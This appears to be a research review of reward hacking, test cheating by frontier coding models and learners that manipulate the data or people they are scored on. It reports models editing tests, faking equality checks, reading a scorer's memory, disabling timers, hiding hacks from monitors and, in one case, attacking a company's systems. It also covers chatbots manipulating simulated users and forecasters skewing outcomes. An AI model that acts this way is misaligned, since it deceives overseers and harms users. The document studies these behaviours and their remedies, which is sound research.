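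Exploit rates also differ by developer. In Thaman's tests, OpenAI's reasoning models had exploit rates between 6.8 and 11.8 percent, while the two Claude 4.5 models had no exploits, although their training also included reinforcement learning. This suggests that other parts of training can suppress hacking. But Claude's advantage does not hold on every test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.

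The Cursor researchers had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs in SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful fixes came from looking up a known solution. An agent can exploit the benchmark this way only if it can find the answer online or in the project's files, so a model that rarely does this in a sealed environment may do it often elsewhere.

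### Evaluations of newer models

None of the benchmark comparisons above includes the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Evaluations of their recent predecessors give mixed results.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to a summary of the report by URIBurner, a linked-data site. That figure is a share of successful runs, so it can't be compared with o3's 0.7 percent, which is a share of all runs. Rogero also quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, another coding benchmark. Thaman had recorded no exploits by its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, on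 standard tasks. The tests differ too much to show that the newer model is worse, but finding no exploits on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model won't exploit another.

METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR usually measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved METR's post.

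When cheating is not counted as success, Sol was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol, the model with the most detected cheating, was therefore not the most capable. The choice of count matters for studies of thresholds, because a researcher who counts cheating as success will find that the models that cheat most are also the most capable.

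Developers report lower rates for some later models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives these figures for tasks that models could not complete honestly.

| Test | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
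| Impossible computer-use tasks | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These tasks had no honest solution, so Mythos Preview could not have lowered its hacking rate by solving more of them. It was either less willing to cheat or less successful at it, and a more capable model seems unlikely to be less successful. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports a low overall level of misaligned behavior, similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. That assessment also covers deception and cooperation with misuse, so it does not measure hacking alone.

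OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when tested without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The update also noted limits in monitoring and evidence that the model could recognize evaluations.

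### Recognizing tests and cheating with more skill

A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. If stronger models are better at recognizing tests, hacking rates could fall with capability while behavior in ordinary use stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation. However, most developers hide or summarize their models' reasoning, and a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such remarks by altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations, which made the model more likely to misbehave in some tests.

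Hacking rates also don't distinguish simple cheats from elaborate ones. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also used less obvious methods, such as returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or counting calls to a function and changing its result accordingly. Making the test files read-only would prevent test editing but not these other methods.

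Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they cheat more often. The most serious case in the review occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. An event like this hardly affects an average hacking rate, but it is far more serious than many cases of models editing test files.

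Misunderstanding the task does not fully explain more elaborate cheating. In one case, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and disabled the timer's safeguards so that its code seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan fit the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

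More sophisticated cheating may also be harder to detect, which would lower the measured rate. METR found o3's hacks fairly easy to spot because the model described them openly. If a developer penalizes only the hacks that a monitor catches, training may favor the ones it misses. METR therefore advised evaluators to look more closely if blatant hacking disappeared, and suggested that developers fix the scoring program whenever they find an exploit.

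## Predictors that can change the data they are scored on

A predictor may be able to make its task easier by changing the data it is scored on, even though it usually has no test files to edit. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its users like, but also by changing what they like or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes experiments in which changing the training method was sometimes enough to make predictors start doing this, even though the scoring rule stayed the same.

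*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data that the learner itself causes. It can be desirable. For example, when a collision warning makes a driver brake, the預predicted collision doesn't happen, as the designer intended.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behavior is *present* if that behavior would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would act on it more often than chance, and *hidden* if the learner would not. It is *pursued* if the learner does act on it. For example, a model could get a perfect test score by memorizing the test answers. Researchers normally keep those answers out of training, so this incentive is present but hidden.

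A learner may not exploit its score because the incentive to do so is hidden, in which case a larger network or longer training will not change its behavior. If the incentive is revealed, the learner may be too small, too briefly trained or unlucky, or it may have found an easier way to score well. Greater capability could then lead it to start exploiting the score, so a capability threshold can exist only when the incentive is revealed.

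Behavior alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training method reveals.

### A prediction problem with a shortcut

In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so predicting zero for each is best if the learner doesn't influence the data. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

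Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. The table shows the expected errors once each strategy is under way.

| Predictions | Error on first number | Error on second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zero for the first, just over 0.5 for the second | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The false prediction adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the error on the second number but removes all the error on the first. It therefore lowers the total error whenever the first number's variance is greater than 0.25.

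Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this opportunity. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, which pulls the second prediction toward zero. The benefit comes one step later, and the calculation does not link it to the earlier prediction.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by their latest score and replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used gradient descent on the same loss, but one that happened to predict above 0.5 had a lower error at the next step, so it was more likely to be copied.

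Learners in large populations often exploited the shortcut. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that finds it by chance, just as larger groups of answers in GRPO are more likely to contain a working exploit. Shorter intervals also led to more exploitation, because selection could act more often before gradient descent pulled the predictions back to zero.

### How selection rewards influence

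The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, so the intended behavior is to defect. Cooperation is the failure because it gives up reward now to improve the learner's future situation. Ordinary learners defected, but large populations under selection often cooperated.

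Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that selection works over a longer period than the learner does. If selection ranks learners every ten steps, a learner that cooperated at step nine has an advantage in the ranking at step ten.

This can't explain why some populations cooperated even when selection took place at every step. The other proposed reason is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is collecting the reward for that earlier choice, and selection favors its current policy.

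The researchers illustrate this with five cooperating learners, one of which suddenly defects. They describe the first two steps and say the cycle then repeats, but if we continue the example under the same rules, defection dies out.

| Step | First learner | Second learner | Other three | Change after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Second copies first |
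| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | First copies second |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | First copies a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | First copies a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Second copies a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Second copies a cooperator |

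The researchers tested the explanations separately in two control experiments. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop of reinforcement learning that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected under the first explanation.

The other control used Q-learning with no outer loop. This method averages the reward each action has earned and usually chooses the action with the higher average. If the previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner usually repeats its previous action, so when it switches to defecting, it soon gets a run of −0.5 rewards. These lower the average for defection until the learner switches back.

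The researchers gave the Q-learner a false memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. With this setup, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. Without such a start, it always defected. A learner can therefore fail the test without any selection loop, but the rate of one in three applies only to this setup.

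### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will click. The service puts an article of that type in the top position. This makes users of the same type as the visitor slightly more interested in that type of article, and changes how often they return in proportion to their interest in it.

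The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which favored the most accurate learners every ten steps. With this training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. The user base typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Better predictors might cause more drift simply because they put more appealing articles at the top, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Learners under selection caused less drift than ordinary learners at low accuracy, and more only at accuracies above 60 percent. The researchers infer that only relatively strong predictors can act on the incentive that selection reveals.

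This is the closest result in these experiments to a capability threshold for predictors, but it is weak evidence for one. The researchers did not vary the learners' capability. They measured accuracy, which depends partly on the drift. Suppose a recommender has equal numbers of two types of user, and predicts one type correctly 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent. If the second type leaves, the recommender's accuracy rises to 80 percent although its skill has not changed. High accuracy may therefore be a result of drift rather than a condition for causing it.

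Timing alone could also explain why learners under selection caused less drift at low accuracy. They reached any given accuracy sooner, so their users had less time to change.

The figure of 60 percent is also hard to reconcile with the published equations. These make the chance of a click on each type of article proportional to the exponential of the user's interest in it, and they require the squares of the ten interests to add up to 1. The favorite type can then have at most about a 24 percent chance of a click, so no recommender could expect to be right more often than that. The experiment must have included some detail that the paper omits, perhaps a scaling factor, and the location of the threshold would depend on it.

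The researchers stress that they built the simulation so that every recommendation changes its users. They present the experiment as a test of whether selection increases the drift. They got similar results with other settings only if the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users could change faster than the users' interests.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next step easier passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the unit tests, this reduced exploitation to nearly the level of ordinary training and eliminated the Q-learner's failures. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

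In the news recommender, context swapping had no noticeable effect on drift under selection and slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the users come to differ between copies, so a good prediction in one copy may be a bad one in another.

The failure also makes the cause of the drift somewhat less certain. With 20 copies and a ranking every ten steps, a learner would not return to any copy before the next ranking, so it could not benefit directly from its own influence. If the extra drift continued anyway, some of it may have been a side effect of faster learning rather than the result of a revealed incentive.

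### Recommenders that plan ahead

Later recommender experiments rewarded the learner for long-term engagement, which gave it a direct incentive to influence users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, objected that the learners in the earlier study did not resemble those used in modern recommenders. They trained a Q-learner to make 30 political recommendations to each simulated user. In their simulation, articles from the opposing side make users more attached to their own side.

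The recommender first identified which side the user was on, then showed mostly opposing articles, and finally showed articles that matched the user's strengthened views. This can increase total clicks. For example, one left-wing user begins with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking a right-wing one. If those chances stayed the same, 30 left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles raised the chance of clicking a left-wing article to 75 percent, the simulation's upper limit, the average would be 16 clicks, with 1 from those ten articles and 15 from the 20 left-wing articles that followed.

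The learner did not treat centrist users this way, since it could not polarize them. A simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, so their result shows that the best policy can include manipulation, but not how capable a learner must be to find that policy.

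Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared simulated recommenders that maximized immediate engagement with others that planned ahead. The researchers scored the articles users chose by both the users' preferences at the time and their initial preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
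|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement, but its users ended up choosing articles that would have had almost no appeal to them at the start. The recommender that did not plan ahead also changed preferences somewhat, so influence on users does not by itself show that a learner is pursuing an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender that planned ahead would act on that incentive, and they caution that real settings may differ.

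### Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbots that learn from user ratings are scored on approval rather than accuracy, but they too can influence the people who score them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use, and some gave high ratings when it encouraged the behavior. The model learned to encourage those users and give the rest suitable advice, even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. In a version where the two groups differed only in their favorite color, it learned to encourage users who liked red.

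Much of this is flattery, which earns approval without first changing the user. A setting called action advice is closer to the recommender experiments. Simulated users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this link between harmful choices and better ratings is unrealistic.

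They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which should give a model more opportunity to influence later ratings. Harmful behavior did not increase significantly, but training was unstable, so this result is not very reassuring.

### Results by model size

Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters all became more harmful when Williams and colleagues trained them in the same settings. This shows that the problem occurs in more than one model, but the experiment is a poor basis for ranking the three sizes because the researchers tuned this training less carefully.

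Models of the same size can also respond differently. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, often from a low base. In the Qwen model's sales pitches, for instance, misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to as much as 1.4 percent. The exception was disinformation in social media posts, which fell in the Llama model but nearly tripled in the Qwen model under one of the training methods.

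The best evidence on model size comes from Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of three of these settings, using three seeds for each. Half the simulated users in each setting rewarded harmful answers. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and how much it exploited those users. A value of 1 would mean that exploitation always increased with size.

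| Setting | Correlation with size |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Action advice | 0.81 |
| Political questions | 0.72 |

To find out why the direction changed, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the action-advice setting more like therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and made both groups write in the same style.

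The measure probably contributes to the reversal. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were to vulnerable users than to others, so a model that flatters everyone gets a low score. In the two settings with positive correlations, the model had to recognize vulnerable users from their writing. Larger models may have scored higher there partly because they were better at telling the groups apart.

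Safety training seems to be why larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat training exploited these users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Differences in training may also matter more than size among released chatbots. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, found that models from the same developer resembled each other more than models of similar size did.

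One model did show something like a threshold in training time. In the therapy setting, exploitation by the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply and overtook that of the two smaller versions. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions also started at zero and remained much less harmful, but training stopped after 300 steps, so their exploitation might have risen with more training.

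## A forecast that changes the probability of its event

Publishing a forecast, such as a newspaper's prediction of a bank run, can change the probability of the event it predicts. Researchers call such a forecast *performative*. This change can happen in a single step, whereas simulated recommenders changed their users over many steps. A simple model shows how much a forecaster scored on outcomes can gain from this influence, and which training methods would teach it to seek that gain.

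Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* gives the event the probability

*q* = *a* + *bp*

Here *a* is the event's probability after a forecast of zero, and *b* is the strength of the forecast's influence. If *b* is 0.6, raising the forecast by ten percentage points makes the event six points more likely. The expected Brier score, or loss, is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *a* + (*b* − 2*a*)*p* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*²

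### The accurate forecast and the best-scoring one

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In this model, it is the solution to *p* = *a* + *bp*, which is *a*/(1 − *b*). The *manipulation-optimal forecast* is the one with the lowest expected loss after accounting for its own effect on the event. The table shows how much the two can differ when *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.6.

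| Published forecast | Probability of the event | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.250 |
| 0.625 (fixed point) | 0.625 | 0.234 |
| 1 (manipulation-optimal) | 0.85 | 0.150 |

A forecaster that announces the event is certain overstates its probability by 15 percentage points, yet scores much better than one that publishes the accurate forecast. Its announcement also makes the event 22.5 percentage points more likely than the accurate forecast would.

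The reason becomes clear if we split the loss into two parts:

expected loss = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part measures inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The fixed point has no inaccuracy, but its event is close to a coin toss, so its penalty is 0.234. A forecast of 1 has a penalty of 0.0225 for inaccuracy and 0.1275 for unpredictability, or 0.15 in total. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty assuming the forecaster cannot change the second part.

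### How much manipulation pays

When a forecast has only a weak influence on its event, manipulation barely lowers the expected loss. If *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.02, the fixed point is 0.4082, and the best forecast, 0.4063, lowers the expected loss by only about 0.0000035. A developer would need more than five billion resolved questions for each forecast to tell their average scores apart at two standard errors, compared with about 80 in the first example.

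The gain is so small because weak influence limits it twice. Each point of misreporting changes the event's probability very little, and the cost in accuracy therefore makes it worth misreporting by only a small amount. As long as the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, the gain is

*b*²(*fixed point* − ½)² ÷ (1 − 2*b*)

Halving a weak influence therefore cuts the gain to about a quarter. The table keeps the fixed point at 0.625 and varies *b*.

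| Influence *b* | Best forecast | Resulting probability | Gain over the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.0010 |
| 0.3 | 0.719 | 0.653 | 0.0035 |
| 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.0469 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.0844 |

Once *b* exceeds one half, the coefficient of *p*² in the loss is negative, so the loss curve is a hump with its lowest point at one end. The best forecast is then 1 if the fixed point is above one half and 0 if it is below. The best forecast can reach an extreme at a smaller *b*, and in this table it does so at about 0.43. This threshold depends on how strongly people react to the forecast, so a more skilled forecaster does not cross it unless people also react more strongly.

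Few experiments measure *b*, but one allows a rough estimate. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, asked people to take either one box or two, after telling them that an AI had predicted their choice. The "AI" always predicted one box for one group and two boxes for the other, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over five rounds. In the last round, 31 percent of the group with two-box predictions took one box. If the groups were about equal in size, about 49 percent of the other group did. The difference gives a *b* of about 0.18, at which manipulation would improve the Brier score by about 0.0008. The predictions also determined how much money was in the second box, so ordinary forecasts may have less influence.

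### Training methods that credit the effect

Whether a forecaster learns to exploit its influence depends on how training uses the outcomes. The simplest method is to publish a forecast, collect the outcomes and fit the next forecast to them. In the first example, the event happens 55 percent of the time when the forecast is 0.5, so the next forecast is 0.55. The event then becomes 58 percent likely, and each further round moves the forecast 40 percent of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

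A method that credits the forecast's effect also counts how a small change in the forecast would change the event. The slope of the loss is then

2(*p* − *q*) + *b*(1 − 2*p*)

The first term is the slope with the outcome held fixed, and the second is the part of the slope that comes from the forecast's influence on the outcome. The table shows the forecasts from both methods, starting at 0.5, with each step equal to half the slope. With this step size, ignoring the forecast's influence gives the same forecasts as retraining on past outcomes.

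| Step | Forecast, effect ignored | Forecast, effect credited | Event's probability, effect credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.610 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| 4 | 0.609 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.872 | 0.773 |
| 6 | 0.619 | 0.996 | 0.848 |
| 7 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.850 |

The first steps are identical because the credit for influence is zero at 0.5. By the second step the paths have separated, and the method that credits the effect passes the fixed point without slowing down. But this method does not always find the best forecast. If it starts below 0.25, on the other side of the hump, it moves down to 0, where the loss of 0.25 is worse than the accurate forecast's 0.234.

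Treutlein and Hudson sort common training methods by this distinction in a post. Ordinary gradient descent on a resolved outcome treats the outcome as a constant. Programmers can impose the same restriction with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to leave part of a calculation out of the gradient. Under suitable conditions, both lead to fixed points. A policy-gradient method that publishes sampled forecasts and reinforces those that score well does credit a forecast's effect on the outcome. So does Q-learning if it estimates the score that each possible forecast earns when published. A search over training settings can indirectly reintroduce this credit, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

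*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of machine-learning research on performative prediction, lists several methods that deliberately give a model credit for its effect on its own data. They estimate how the model changes the data and then minimize the resulting loss.

Treutlein and Hudson caution that, on new questions, a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training encouraged. For example, a forecaster trained only on historical data could still choose the forecast with the highest expected score once it has learned that people will read its forecasts.

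A fixed point can also be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Repeated retraining moves the forecast away from the middle one, so a forecaster that starts at 55 percent ends near 10 percent and one that starts at 65 percent ends near 90 percent. Both final forecasts are accurate and have the same expected Brier score, but the one near 90 percent helps to ruin the bank.

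### Sampled forecasts that share one outcome

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained language-model forecasters with a version of GRPO that compared eight sampled forecasts of each event on the same outcome. The events had already resolved, so the forecasts could not influence them. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, uses the linear model to show what this method would do if forecasts did affect events.

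Let *P* be the forecast that people saw, and let the event's probability be *q* = *a* + *bP*, where *b* is the forecast's influence. The expected loss of a sampled forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the same for every sample, so it cancels when training subtracts the group's average, leaving only how close each sample was to *q*. If *P* was not one of the samples, none of them affected *q*, and the comparison favors the accurate forecast. Although *b* still helps determine *q*, training doesn't reward any sample for that influence.

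If training publishes one of the eight samples at random, each has only a one-in-eight chance of affecting the event. Suppose seven samples in the first example are 0.625 and the eighth is 1.

| How the outcome arises | Loss of 0.625 | Loss of 1 | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, after a separate forecast of 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.375 | 0.625, by 0.141 |
| Shared, after one of the eight at random | 0.227 | 0.347 | 0.625, by 0.120 |
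| Separate for each forecast, after its publication | 0.234 | 0.150 | 1, by 0.084 |

Random publication gives the forecast of 1 a little credit, but far too little for training to favor it. When the samples are close together, even less credit remains, because publishing one sample changes every sample's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the group's average score removes nearly all of that change, and training pushes the forecasts toward the fixed point.

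This protection applies only to comparisons within a group. If a developer ran several forecasters separately and kept the one with the best average score, each forecaster would receive full credit for making its own events more predictable.

### Other scoring rules and reactions

Accuracy and score can also conflict under scoring rules other than the Brier score and when the reaction is not a straight line. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. They also show that, under mild conditions, if the reaction is a smooth function drawn at random, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

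However, they limit how inaccurate the best forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most *b*, the forecast's influence on the event's probability, times the forecast's distance from one half. With an influence of 0.2, the forecast can be off by at most ten percentage points. In their simulations, the largest error equaled this limit for influences up to one half. Beyond that, the largest error declines because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly accurate.

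The logarithmic score, which penalizes the forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has a limit less than half as large. In the first example, the best forecast under this score is about 0.91, which makes the event about 80 percent likely. The forecaster stays below 1 because the penalty for giving probability 1 to an event that doesn't happen is infinite, but its forecast is still 11 points too high.

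For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the forecast's maximum influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to accurate as desired, but the incentives become extremely uneven. In the first example, the exponential rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use can reduce the error to one percentage point, with a best forecast of 0.65 and an event probability of 0.64. A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half, so a model trained on such a rule might learn almost nothing about events near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has similarly uneven incentives.

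With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Roughly, a forecaster can always misreport in a direction that barely affects its score directly but moves the event toward more predictable outcomes. The researchers also simulated events with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear reactions. Across the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent, for example, to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The error correlated at 0.31 with the strength of the forecast's influence and at 0.41 with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probability. Both factors also appear in the formula for the gain in the linear model.

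Chan examined a different reaction, in which confident forecasts make an event less predictable. If a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, some supporters may stay at home. Suppose the candidate's chance would be 80 percent if forecasts had no influence. Under Chan's equations, the fixed point is about 73 percent, but a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing 68 percent, which leaves the candidate with a 76 percent chance. The forecaster in the first example looks overconfident, but manipulation makes this one look too cautious, so a developer who watched only for extreme forecasts would miss it.

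Chan proposes auditing forecasters and fining them for misreporting. In the first example, adding a fine equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the fixed point lowers the best forecast from 1 to 0.72, and a fine five times as large lowers it to 0.64. As long as the forecaster also earns a proper score, no finite fine completely removes the incentive to misreport. A fixed salary with a fine does remove it, but the auditor must then know the true probability well enough to detect a misreport, which would leave little need for the forecast. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

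### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecast usually affects an event because someone acts on it, so one remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half then prevents many infections, while a forecast of one half or less guarantees them, so no single forecast can be accurate. But a pair of forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it, is accurate whatever officials decide.

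The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, the probability of infection would depend on the forecast even after officials had chosen their policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if a designer knows only which variables affect which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that an accurate conditional forecast exists. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about their dishes. A forecaster can still influence the choice of dish, perhaps by predicting a poor meal so that the professor orders something cheap.

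Ordinary scoring may not reward accurate forecasts even when they exist. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the doctor chooses the first treatment, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely claims the first works only 20 percent of the time, the doctor chooses the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The first treatment is then never given, so the false claim is never tested.

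Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and rewarding each with the difference between its score and the other's. An easier event improves both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the decision toward it. If both tell the same lie about the first treatment, each gets zero, but either can do better by telling the truth. When one does, the doctor, who believes the more favorable forecast for each treatment, chooses the first treatment. The honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all forecasters, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can ensure that forecasters are honest about the best action in every equilibrium.

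The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, that forecasts are conditional on actions, and that the decision-maker follows a suitable rule, such as believing the more favorable forecast. It shows only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the decision-maker does not take. Hudson has not extended the proof to forecasters with different information, which is the usual situation when people ask several experts.

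Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with randomly generated probabilities, where models made predictions about eight actions with eight possible outcomes each. Training deliberately credited the models for their effect on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, they became very accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. It worked fastest when the competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same model, and in that setup it did better than removing the credit for influence.

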